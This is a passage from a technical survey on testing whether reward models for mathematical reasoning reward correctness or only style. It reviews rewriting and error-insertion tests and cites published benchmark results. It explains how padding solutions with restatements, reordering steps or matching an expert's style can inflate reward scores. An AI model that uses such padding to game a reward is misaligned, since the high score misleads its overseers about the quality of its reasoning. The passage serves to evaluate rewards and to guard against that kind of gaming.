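The remaining remedy is to label the reasoning. A tester can take traces that all reached the right answer to the same problem, have a person or a strong model mark each as sound or flawed, and compute the AUROC between the two groups. A reward that depends only on the answer will score 50%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a prompt for a model judge. Under this prompt, the judge must assess the validity of the reasoning and not the writing style, find the earliest flawed step, and mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the answer is right. The listed flaws include guessing, logical and arithmetic errors, misuse of theorems, and skipping intermediate steps. Experts often leave out steps that a reader can fill in, so a judge that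 counts skipped steps as flaws would mark down their terse style, and style would then affect the labels as well as the reward.

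## Rewriting correct traces without changing the reasoning

Controlling for style works only for the features that a tester thinks to measure. A rewriting test avoids this limit by changing the style directly. The tester rewrites a correct trace, keeping every inference and the answer the same, and scores both versions. If the rewrite changed only the style, any difference in score comes from style, including features the tester didn't think to measure.

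In the baker example, rewriting the teacher's solution in the policy's chatty style lowers the score from +3.35 to −2.54, a drop of 5.89 points, although the solution is still right. Learned rewards have no natural unit, so it makes sense to compare this drop with the usual gap between right and wrong traces for the same problem. Here that gap is 1.79, so the drop is 3.3 times as large.

A full version of the test goes like this:

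1. Collect correct traces, some by experts and some by the policy, for held-out problems.
2. Have a person or a language model rewrite each expert trace in the policy's style and each policy trace in the expert's.
3. Check that the calculations, inferences and answer are the same as before.
4. Check that the style did change.
5. Score both versions, combining step scores by the same rule that training or reranking will use.
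6. Divide the change in score by the gap between right and wrong traces.

The spread of the reward changes matters as well as their average. If half the traces gain three points and half lose three, the average change is zero, but the ranking changes substantially. Comparing the changes with the reward gap between right and wrong traces can also be misleading. If the policy writes more tidily when it is right, that gap already includes some effect of style, so the effect of the rewrite looks too small.

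### Whether the rewrite removes the expert's style

A rewrite that keeps the marks of the expert's style can't show whether the reward depends on them. If the baker critic responds to terse equations, replacing "sold" with "purchased" leaves the score at +3.35, and the reward seems invariant. Removing the marks from only some traces can also mislead. If the rewriter removes them from one trace in five, the average drop is 0.2 × 5.89 = 1.18 points, which is less than the gap of 1.79, so a critic that mostly rewards style would pass.

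Light rewrites often leave signs of which model wrote a text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, a classifier identified which of seven models had written a text with 98.7% accuracy. Translating the text into another language and back lowered this only to 96.7%, while paraphrasing lowered it to 53.1%, compared with 14% for guessing. Even after the rewrite in a different style, a second classifier trained on examples of the rewrites identified the source more than 99% of the time.

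A tester can train a separate classifier to tell expert traces from policy traces and run it on the rewrites. If the classifier still labels the rewritten expert traces as the expert's, the rewrite was too light. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks for questions that models may have memorised, suggests another check. Because near-copies make the measured effect smaller, *CleanScore* repeats its analysis on the deepest rewrites alone. It also correlates each rewrite's similarity to the original with the size of the effect, and found a correlation close to zero. If deeper rewrites of expert traces changed the score more, including the shallow ones would understate the effect.

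### Rephrasing and changes in length

The published tests that rewrite step-by-step solutions have been run on process reward models, not on rewards learned from demonstrations. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o rewrite solutions from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people had marked the errors. They used four kinds of rewrite that preserve the meaning. The first rephrased the steps, for example turning "Compute the sum of the first three terms" into "Add the initial three numbers together". Two others made the steps wordier or more concise, and the fourth reordered statements within a step. These rewrites make up half of their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench.

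They scored the results with two models, taking the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change, followed by the standard deviation.

| Rewrite | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 / 0.03 | −0.02 / 0.05 |
| More words | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.03 / 0.06 |
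| Fewer words | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.04 / 0.07 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.05 |

These changes are small compared with those from the benchmark's corruptions, which lowered the average score by between 0.07 and 0.85. All eight average changes are negative, even though one rewrite lengthens the traces and another shortens them. Perhaps any rewriting by GPT-4o lowers the score slightly. Another possible explanation is that most of the originals already scored close to 1, which left more room for random changes to lower the score than to raise it.

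When the critic's probability is near 1, a small change in it can also mean a large change in reward. R-AIRL uses the critic's logit as the reward, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the reward by 0.70, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers it by only 0.04. The comparison should use logits when the reward is computed this way.

GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and also checked that the operations, results and conclusion had stayed the same. People reviewed only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5. If GPT-4o missed a rewrite that broke the reasoning but barely changed the score, the rewrite stayed in the data and counted as evidence of invariance, even though the reward had failed to detect an error.

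The rephrasings that Tiwari and colleagues give as examples also change little. The rephrased step keeps its formula, "2 + 4 + 6 = 12", and its place in the layout. So the results are good evidence that these two models are mostly unaffected by wording, at least in ordinary solutions (rephrasing had a much larger effect on the output of a policy trained against a smaller Skywork model). They are weak evidence about layout, and they can't show what happens when a rewrite removes the style of the experts a critic learned from, because neither model learned from experts.

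### Restatements, reordered steps and confident words

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, made larger changes and found larger effects. They had a language model write five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, then had it insert an error into half of the solutions. After exclusions, 4,687 solutions remained. They altered these in three ways:

- inserting restatements, such as "Let me restate what we have so far" followed by a paraphrase;
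- reordering the steps, subject to the rule that no step may use a quantity before another step has defined it;
- starting each step with a confident phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

Write S(x) for the score of solution x, A(x) for the altered solution, and Y for whether the final answer is right. *Correlation collapse* is the fall in the correlation between score and correctness:

$$\Delta\rho = \rho\big(S(x), Y\big) - \rho\big(S(A(x)), Y\big).$$

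*Score inflation* is the average of S(A(x)) − S(x), and the *inflation rate* is the share of solutions for which S(A(x)) > 1.1 × S(x). Score inflation and a collapse in correlation can each occur without the other. Adding 0.2 to every score inflates the scores but preserves the correlation, while shuffling the scores among the solutions destroys the correlation but leaves the average unchanged.

The inflation rate uses a relative threshold, so a solution that rises from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as inflated, while one that starts at 0.95 can never count if the maximum score is 1. It also gives wrong results for rewards that can be negative, such as R-AIRL's. A solution whose reward stays at −2 would count as inflated, because −2 is greater than 1.1 × −2 = −2.2. The average change doesn't have this problem.

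Each cell in the last three columns gives the correlation collapse and then the inflation rate.

| Model | Correlation before | Restatements | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 / 22.4% | 0.152 / 32.8% | 0.011 / 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 / 47.6% | 0.035 / 21.5% | 0.015 / 13.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 / 1.9% | −0.014 / 1.4% | 0.002 / 2.8% |
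| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.412 | 0.048 / 11.8% | 0.115 / 30.2% | 0.020 / 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 / 38.8% | 0.049 / 15.1% | 0.010 / 8.1% |

Confident words had little effect on any of the five reward models. Reordering lowered the correlation most for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, while restatements lowered it most for Qwen and DeepSeek. RLHFlow's correlation was already so low that it had little room to fall. Inserting neutral filler instead of restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012, so extra text alone explains about a tenth of the effect. The correlation for a general language model prompted to judge correctness started at 0.340 and fell by at most 0.014 under any of the changes.

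The sensitivity to order fits an earlier result. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed scores considerably, while removing the problem statement barely changed them.

Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ_η and is unrelated both to correctness and to the original scores, whose standard deviation is σ_S, the new correlation is

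$$\rho' = \rho \, \frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}}.$$

Reordering the steps lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. Noise would need 1.33 times the spread of the original scores to cause that drop, but noise is probably not the right description. In the paper's plot of Math-Shepherd's scores, the wrong solutions scored higher after reordering while the right ones stayed roughly where they were, and noise unrelated to correctness would not do that. This is worse than noise for anyone optimising against the reward, because some wrong solutions can score higher if their steps are reordered. Two of the three reordering strategies move the step that the model scores highest to the front or the back, so an arbitrary reordering might have a smaller effect.

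### How averaging rewards padding

Restatements can raise a score through arithmetic alone. Suppose a solution's score is the average over its steps. If k steps average r and a rewrite adds m restatements that average r′, the score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(r' - r).$$

If a solution has eight steps averaging 0.6, adding four restatements that each score 0.9 raises its average to (4.8 + 3.6)/12 = 0.7 without any new reasoning. With enough restatements, the average approaches 0.9. If the restatements score below the existing average, the average falls, which is apparently what happened with Math-Shepherd, whose average score dropped by 0.027. This calculation assumes that the original steps keep their scores, but a real process reward model scores each step based on everything before it, so the restatements may change those scores too.

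Weak solutions gain more from padding than strong ones do. With the same four restatements, eight steps averaging 0.4 rise to 0.57, and the gap between the two solutions shrinks from 0.2 to 0.13. If every solution is padded this way, every gap shrinks by a third and the correlation with correctness stays the same. The correlation falls when the restatements' scores, or their share of the solution, vary from one solution to the next. Padding can also raise a wrong solution's score above that of an unpadded right one.

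The rule for combining step scores probably explains much of the difference between the two studies of the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score, which extra steps can't raise if the original steps keep their scores. Shihab and colleagues used the mean for all five models, and restatements raised the scores of nearly half of the solutions by more than 10%. The kind of rewrite also differed, since adding words within a step doesn't change the number of steps. Invariance therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, and a result under one rule may not hold under another.

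Fanconi and colleagues also average over length in R-AIRL. In the dense version, adding 40 tokens that average +2.5 to an 80-token trace that averages −0.5 would raise the trace's average to +0.5, and restatements in the expert's style might well score that high. Padding could raise the interval version's average in the same way. The sparse version copies the last token's score to every earlier token, so the average equals that score and padding can't dilute it, although padding could still change how the critic scores the last token. The main experiments cover training, reranking and locating errors but don't test rewriting, so whether padding works on R-AIRL is an open question.

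### Rewrites that break the reasoning

The reward should fall if a rewrite damages the reasoning. To see how often rewrites did so, Shihab and colleagues had three annotators check 500 altered solutions without knowing the scores. The annotators rejected 1.1% of the solutions with confident words, 3.6% of those with restatements and 11.3% of the reordered ones, despite the rule about dependencies between steps.

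The researchers removed the solutions that annotators rejected, but the annotators read only 500, so many broken reorderings probably stayed in the data. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose reordering broke the reasoning in 11.3% of the correct solutions and a good reward scored these like wrong ones. The average gap between correct and wrong solutions would shrink by 11.3%, and the correlation by about the same proportion. That would account for about 0.04 of Math-Shepherd's observed fall of 0.152, leaving most of it unexplained. For Qwen, the predicted fall is about 0.05, more than the observed 0.035, so its apparent sensitivity to order could be entirely a correct response to broken reasoning.

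Machine-made paraphrases can go wrong more often than this. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) studied paraphrases of mathematical statements (questions, not solutions). In their own dataset, 7 of the 15 paraphrases that changed a logical connective (47%) were incorrect. They also found errors in 4 of 129 groups in a published benchmark, MathCheck, and removing those four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

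They flagged a paraphrase as suspect if at least six of nine models answered the original correctly but failed on the paraphrase. A tester could adapt this to traces by asking several judge models whether the original and the rewrite are each valid, then reading by hand any rewrite that most of them reject after accepting the original. The judges should be separate from the reward under test, because selecting rewrites by how that reward responds to them would bias the result.

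### The rewriter's own style

When a language model rewrites a trace, it also makes changes out of habit, such as fixing typos or tidying the layout. Suppose a rewriter turns the teacher's solution into the policy's chatty style and also adds headings, which lower the baker critic's score by one point. The score falls from +3.35 to −3.54, so the chatty style appears to lower it by 6.89 points when it actually lowers it by 5.89.

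Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. The tester has the rewriter turn the chatty version back into the teacher's style and compares the two rewrites, leaving the original out. Both now have the headings. The second rewrite scores 3.35 − 1 = +2.35, and the difference is 2.35 − (−3.54) = 5.89, which is the true effect. In symbols, if Re(y, s) is a rewrite of trace y in style s, the estimate for an expert trace is the average of

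$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{policy}), \text{expert})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, \text{policy})\big).$$

They tested the method on a case where they could be fairly sure of the answer, because a film review's first letter should have almost no effect on its reward. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel, but it also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it was rewritten to start with a consonant, and stayed at −5.6 when it was rewritten back. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute a two-point loss to the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

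The correction assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both directions, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of style. The first assumption is doubtful for reasoning traces, because making a terse solution chatty means inventing connecting words, while making a chatty one terse may drop a step, such as the subtraction.

The second rewrite may also fail to recover the expert's style. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, the rewriting model had instructions to match the register of human company filings, yet a classifier separated its output from human text almost perfectly. (The texts also differed in kind, since the model's were summaries and the human ones were extracts.) If the baker critic recognised only half of the return rewrites as the teacher's style, the double comparison would give about 2.9 points instead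 of 5.89. With human experts, a single rewrite may therefore overstate the effect of style and a double rewrite may understate it, so it's worth reporting both. Reber and colleagues also suggest comparing the score distributions of the originals and the double rewrites, which should match if the rewriter changed only what it was asked to change.

Later work has mostly tried to make the rewrites cleaner or the errors easier to account for:

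- *VoirDire* (2026), which concerns language models as judges, splits the change in a judgement into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality under assessment, other changes by the rewriter, and noise. Its conclusion is that checks needn't remove every error as long as the errors stay small next to the intended change.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) locates the passages that carry a feature before asking a model to add or remove it, so that the edit can be minimal.
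- *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) replaces the rewriter with fixed rules that delete one behaviour, such as formatting or a closing summary, and keep the remaining text word for word. A check of 10,907 outputs with the summary removed found none that had lost its answer line.

Rules add no style of their own, but they change only the features that somebody has listed, and the reason for rewriting was to avoid needing such a list. Another option is a placebo. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, compared deleting the answer from a passage with deleting an equally long piece of other text. Similarly, the rewriter could reword a policy trace in the policy's own style, and any change in the score would be the effect of rewriting alone.

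### Comparing rankings instead of scores

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) handle imperfect rewrites differently, by applying the same change to a good response and a bad one and checking whether the reward still ranks the good one higher. A change that makes both a little worse shouldn't affect the ranking. They tested ten general-purpose reward models with 28 kinds of change, from paraphrases to typos. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate before the changes lost its lead under 18 of them.

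This design can miss a reward's dependence on style, which is the fault that matters here. Rewriting both a right and a wrong trace from the teacher's style into the policy's lowers both scores by 5.89 points. The right trace still scores 1.79 points higher than the wrong one, so the baker critic passes.

One of their changes swapped the answer formats in the original benchmark's mathematics problems, where the right solution always put its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always put it under a heading. Accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. The content was the same, so the reward must have relied partly on the box. Paraphrasing had a much smaller effect. It lowered the accuracy of a reward model they trained themselves by 4.9 points on reasoning tasks, compared with 21.9 for the other changes together.

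The baker critic would fail this kind of swap because it scores a wrong trace in the teacher's style higher than a correct one in the policy's style. Running the swap on real traces requires wrong solutions that keep the expert's style.

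## Inserting errors while keeping the expert's style

Experts' demonstrations are mostly correct, so testers have to create wrong solutions in the experts' style. They usually take a correct expert trace, change one step to make it wrong, and leave the rest alone. A reward that measures correctness should give the altered trace a lower score. If the reward scores each token or step, the scores should start to drop at the changed step.

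1. Take correct expert traces for held-out problems.
2. Change one step in each trace and record its position.
3. Check that the step is now wrong and that the trace still looks like the expert's.
4. Score both versions.
5. Report how often the corrupted version scores lower, how large the fall is, and how far the sharpest fall is from the change.

A critic that processes text from left to right, as most language models do, scores each token using only the text up to that point. Both versions therefore get identical scores before the change, and any difference after it must come from the change.

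### Three ways to damage one trace

The teacher's solution to the baker problem was "48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 12 left. 12 ÷ 4 = 3." Here are three versions with errors inserted.

| Variant | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated error | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 14 left. 12 ÷ 4 = 3. | 3 (right) |
| Carried error | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 16 left. 16 ÷ 4 = 4. | 4 (wrong) |
| Missing justification | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. So 3 bags. | 3 (right) |

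The isolated error leaves two clues. The subtraction is wrong, and the next step uses a 12 that no earlier step produced. A reward that only matches numbers between steps could detect the second clue without doing any arithmetic. A reward that depends only on the answer would miss both clues, so a fall in the score shows that the reward depends on more than the answer.

Carrying the error through the later steps removes the mismatch, so only a reward that is sensitive to incorrect subtraction will fall at "48 − 36 = 16". A reward that depends on the final answer also falls, but not until the last step. The total score drops in both cases, so the tester needs to check at which step the reward fell.

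The version with the missing justification contains no false statement, so a lower reward for it suggests that the reward depends on whether the steps support the conclusion. The reward could also fall because the text is shorter, so the tester should compare this drop with the effect of deleting an equally long passage that the argument doesn't need. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and language models had more trouble spotting missing premises than inconsistencies or fabrications. Prompting the models to look for omissions helped, but it also led to more false alarms.

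A gap in a solution isn't always clearly an error. For example, "48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 12 ÷ 4 = 3" leaves out the subtraction, but many experts would write it that way. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the set of solutions with marked errors that PRM-BiasBench builds on, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first unjustified step as an error, even if the step is true. It suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but it did not test this.

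Benchmarks also differ in how they label the steps after an error. In the carried version, "16 ÷ 4 = 4" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to recent Olympiad problems, marks as wrong any step that derives from a mistake. Zheng and colleagues mark only the earliest error, because the status of later steps is debatable. The earliest error is the easier target for an insertion test, because the tester knows where it is.

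*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests a language model as judge by damaging the reasoning and the answer separately. One version keeps the right answer but replaces a number 40% to 70% of the way through the solution, so that a judge can't find the error by reading only the first or last step. Another version changes the final answer and leaves the reasoning intact. If changing the final answer lowers a reward but changing a number in the middle doesn't, the reward depends on the answer.

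### Passing the test with a reward for style

In the toy example, an error lowers the score of the teacher's solution by 1.79 points. Every corrupted trace scores below its original, so the baker critic passes the test even though it mostly rewards style. The test holds style fixed, so it can't measure how much style affects the score.

The size of the fall is still useful in a rewriting test. It is a better comparison for the effect of a rewrite than the gap between natural right and wrong traces, because it includes no effect of style, provided the insertion left the style unchanged.

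### Locating errors with R-AIRL's reward

Fanconi and colleagues ran a version of the test on R-AIRL, and theirs is the main result for a reward learned from demonstrations. They took correct GSM8K solutions by a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had fine-tuned on the human demonstrations, so the style was probably close to the experts' but the text was not theirs. In each solution they changed one operator or number and kept the final answer. If r_t is the reward at token t, their estimate of the error's position is the token with the sharpest fall:

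$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \, \max(0,\; r_{t-1} - r_t).$$

The estimate counts as a hit if it is within one token of the change, or within seven under a looser rule. The interval reward can locate the change only to a block of 15 tokens. Each cell below gives the hit rate and then the chance level, in percent.

| Model | Dense, within 1 token | Dense, within 7 tokens | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 / 11.4 | 54.9 / 31.3 | 65.5 / 52.3 |
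| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 / 12.1 | 80.6 / 33.1 | 86.1 / 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 / 11.7 | 70.3 / 31.8 | 78.9 / 52.9 |

The highest hit rate, 86.1%, is only 30.1 points above chance, because a block of 15 tokens covers a large part of a short solution. The dense Llama reward beat chance by more, 53.7 points, finding the changed token to within one place in 65.8% of traces. All nine results are clearly better than guessing, so these rewards respond to errors in the middle of a solution when the final answer is right.

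It is much less clear how far this extends to other errors, because Fanconi and colleagues had trained the critic on the same kinds of corruption used in the test. For GSM8K, they flipped arithmetic signs, shifted numbers by small random amounts and swapped the final answer with an earlier number, then labelled the results as bad traces. The localisation test therefore shows that the critic recognises these corruptions in new problems, but gives little evidence about whether it would recognise a wrong plan, a missing case or a misread question. A stronger version would leave one kind of corruption out of training and test on that.

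The test traces also contain an error followed by the right answer, which is rare in natural GSM8K solutions. Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in only 7 of 200 solutions with right answers (3.5%), though the share was 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. The method also always picks a position, even when the trace contains no error, so the hit rate doesn't show how often the reward falls just as sharply in a correct solution.

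Fanconi and colleagues do show one natural error, in a solution where the dense Qwen2.5-7B reward stays positive until "12 - 2/3(12) = 4" and then drops. That equation is true, so the mistake must be in how it fits the problem. Training on flipped signs and shifted numbers would not have directly taught the critic to detect this kind of mistake, but it may have learned to do so from the policy traces with wrong answers that were also in its training data. The result is encouraging, but it is a single example that they chose to show.

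### Changing the question instead of the trace

A tester can make a correct trace wrong without touching a word of it, by changing the question. If the baker makes 64 rolls, the teacher's solution for 48 is wrong, and its style is exactly what it was. Tiwari and colleagues included three corruptions of this kind in PRM-BiasBench:

- pairing the trace with an unrelated question;
- changing the numbers in the question, for example from a workplace 3 miles away to one 8 miles away;
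- removing the question altogether.

Their fourth corruption adds a false assumption to the trace, such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". They scored the results with the same two process reward models as in their rewriting test. The table again gives the average change in score, then the standard deviation.

| Corruption | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
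| Mismatched question | −0.32 / 0.35 | −0.20 / 0.25 |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 / 0.25 | −0.45 / 0.30 |
| False assumption | −0.78 / 0.35 | −0.15 / 0.30 |
| Question removed | −0.07 / 0.15 | −0.20 / 0.25 |

These figures come from the paper's summary table and are inconsistent with its text. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises mismatched questions, with most changes around −0.8, while Qwen largely misses them. But in the table, Qwen shows the larger fall. Skywork's mean change there is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its traces can have lost 0.8 or more, whatever the distribution. According to a caption, Qwen also misses false assumptions, but the table shows an average fall of 0.78 for them. Until someone reruns the test, it is unsafe to conclude which model catches which corruption, though both the text and the table show that Qwen responds strongly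 to changed numbers.

If the table's results for false assumptions are correct, the scoring rule may explain part of the difference between the models. Qwen's score is the lowest of its step scores, so one bad step is enough to lower it. Skywork's score comes from the last step and estimates the chance of success. A high estimate is reasonable when the later steps ignore the false assumption and reach the right answer.

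Xu and colleagues made similar changes to the question and measured the effect on reranking. They also tested models trained on correctness. In one setting, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy. In the other, an RLHFlow model that scores whole solutions chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter policy. The figures are average accuracies over four sets of mathematics problems.

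| What the reward model reads | Skywork, best of 16 | RLHFlow, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Wrong question and solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Without the question, reranking kept about 80% of its gain in the first setting and about 70% in the second. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it follows from the question.

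That conclusion is probably too strong. A solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and much of its story, so a model can often work out the question from a line like "48 × 3/4 = 36 sold". Giving the RLHFlow model the wrong question eliminated its entire gain, so it does use the question when it has one. In a separate measurement, changing the question's numbers moved the Skywork model's scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K. This was the absolute change in score, so it doesn't show whether scores fell for correct solutions or rose for wrong ones.

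The results show that these models can rank many natural solutions using only evidence within the solutions, but no reward can catch every error that way. For example, "48 × 3/4 = 36. 36 ÷ 4 = 9" contains only true equations, but it is wrong because the question asks about the rolls that are left. A reward could rerank solutions well and still miss such errors, so an insertion test should include solutions that correctly solve a slightly different problem.

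### Inserted errors and natural ones

An insertion test is useful only if rewards that detect inserted errors also detect the errors that policies make. Two benchmarks allow a rough comparison. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes PRMBench as a set of mathematical solutions with an inserted error, where the model under test has to mark each step as valid or invalid. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models, including any errors the models made. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed.

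A ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors and one on correct solutions. If a model reports an error in every solution, its accuracy on correct solutions is zero, and so is its score. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both benchmarks. The last two models in this selection are general language models prompted to judge the steps, and the others are process reward models.

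| Model | PRMBench (inserted errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |

The benchmarks use different scales, so the order of the models is more informative than the gap between the columns. Skywork-PRM scores slightly above QwQ on inserted errors but 29 points below it on natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one of the two models in PRM-BiasBench, scores almost the same as Skywork-PRM on inserted errors (65.5 on PRMBench) but 28 points higher on natural ones (70.5 on ProcessBench, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026).

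Part of the discrepancy comes from the difficulty of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM leads Skywork-PRM by 11 points on ProcessBench's GSM8K problems and by 45 on its Omni-MATH problems. But even the 11-point lead is far larger than the 0.4-point gap between them on PRMBench. Familiarity with inserted errors may also matter. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained GPRM partly on such errors, which could have helped it achieve the highest PRMBench score in the table.

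Inserted errors may not make a realistic test even when their content matches that of natural errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct inserted mistakes in multiplication. For 100 natural mistakes, the researchers drew 10,000 inserted errors at the same point in the trace, and nearly every natural mistake appeared among them. The trained models still handled their own mistakes far worse than the inserted ones. The paper studied self-correcting policies rather than rewards, but a reward test built from realistic errors could have the same problem.

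Natural errors also differ from inserted ones in where they occur. In ProcessBench, many natural errors come in the first few steps, whereas testers often insert errors in the middle. A reward that tends to dip in the middle of any solution would look good on inserted errors, so the chance level should come from a guess that uses position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) computed this chance level for ProcessBench solutions with errors. The best position-only guess found the first error in 19% of the GSM8K solutions and 23% of the Omni-MATH solutions. A Qwen2.5-7B judge found it in 52% and 33%, which is well above chance on the easy GSM8K problems but not far above it on the hard Omni-MATH ones.

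Some natural steps look wrong until the solution returns to them. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues withheld the later steps, their model placed the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and at the wrong step in 37.6%. Showing it the later steps cut wrong placements to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that turned out to be useful. A critic that scores each token from the preceding text can't use later steps in this way. R-AIRL's localisation test wouldn't reveal this weakness, because a short solution with one changed number has few detours.

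Outside mathematics, natural errors remain hard to locate, even for the newest models. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether language models can identify the step that caused an AI agent's run to fail. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of runs, compared with 21% for the best method that uses only the run's structure. In repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

### Whether corrupted traces look different

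If inserting an error also changes the style, the reward may respond to the style change instead of the error. A language model that inserts a mistake might also tidy the layout or add a hedge such as "approximately", and a critic trained to recognise the expert's writing would lower the score for those changes alone.

To make the wrong solutions for EST-PRM, Shihab and colleagues had the model that wrote each correct solution insert an error in the middle of it, so that both versions had the same author. The error was a miscalculation, a reversed inference or a changed sign. The researchers then reviewed 200 corrupted solutions by hand. The style and formatting were unchanged in 98%, and every corrupted solution that passed the review reached a wrong answer because of the inserted error. With a sample of 200, the true share with changed style or formatting could be as high as 5%, which is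 small enough for most purposes.

Human reviewers can miss marks that a classifier would find, as the studies of source identification show. A simple extra check for arithmetic errors is to replace every number and operator with a placeholder, then train a classifier to separate the original traces from the corrupted ones. The placeholders hide the error, so if the classifier does better than 50% on new problems, the insertion has changed something else. As with rewriting, a placebo shows how much of the fall in reward comes from editing alone. The model that inserts the errors makes a harmless edit at the same place, such as turning "48 − 36 = 12 left" into "12 left, since 48 − 36 = 12".

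Edits by a program avoid the model's habits but can produce errors that nobody would make, such as "48 − 36 = 731". A language model would assign 731 a very low probability at that point, so a reward that only measures how typical a text is would fall sharply there, even though it doesn't measure whether the subtraction is correct. The same reward might not detect a more plausible slip such as 48 − 36 = 22. One remedy is to insert wrong steps that the policy produced in other attempts at the problem, since these are at least mistakes that it makes.

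### Which errors to insert

Published lists of error types help a tester to see what a result covers. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, define seven types for mathematics and seven for programming, which they use to make training data for a reward model. Five of their mathematical types, applied to the teacher's solution, look like this:

| Type | Corrupted trace | Are all the equations true? |
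|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 16 left. 16 ÷ 4 = 4. | No |
| Wrong operation | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 12 left. 12 × 4 = 48. | Yes |
| Dropped case or condition | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 36 ÷ 4 = 9. | Yes |
| Premature answer | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 12. | Yes |
| Unsupported jump | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. So 3 bags. | Yes |

A reward that checks only equations would miss every error except the arithmetic slip. It could still do well on R-AIRL's localisation test, where a changed operator or number usually makes an equation false.

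The other two mathematical error types are confused units and filler without content. Filler is better left to the rewriting tests, because it changes style as much as reasoning. The programming types include a missed edge case, an off-by-one error and a plan too slow for the size of the input. Han and colleagues also use different prompts for isolated errors and errors that carry into later steps. For programming, the model makes a small local change and keeps everything else. For mathematics, it updates the later calculations so that the trace stays consistent and ends in a different answer. Both prompts require the model to preserve most of the wording, order and style.

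The inserted errors should also be of types that policies produce. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models reason about software vulnerabilities, first checked that its error categories occur in real model reasoning, then inserted those errors into valid records to test a judge. *LSR-Ben* (2026) labels each wrong step in science and logic reasoning with a type and a reason, so a tester could use it to decide which types to insert and how often.

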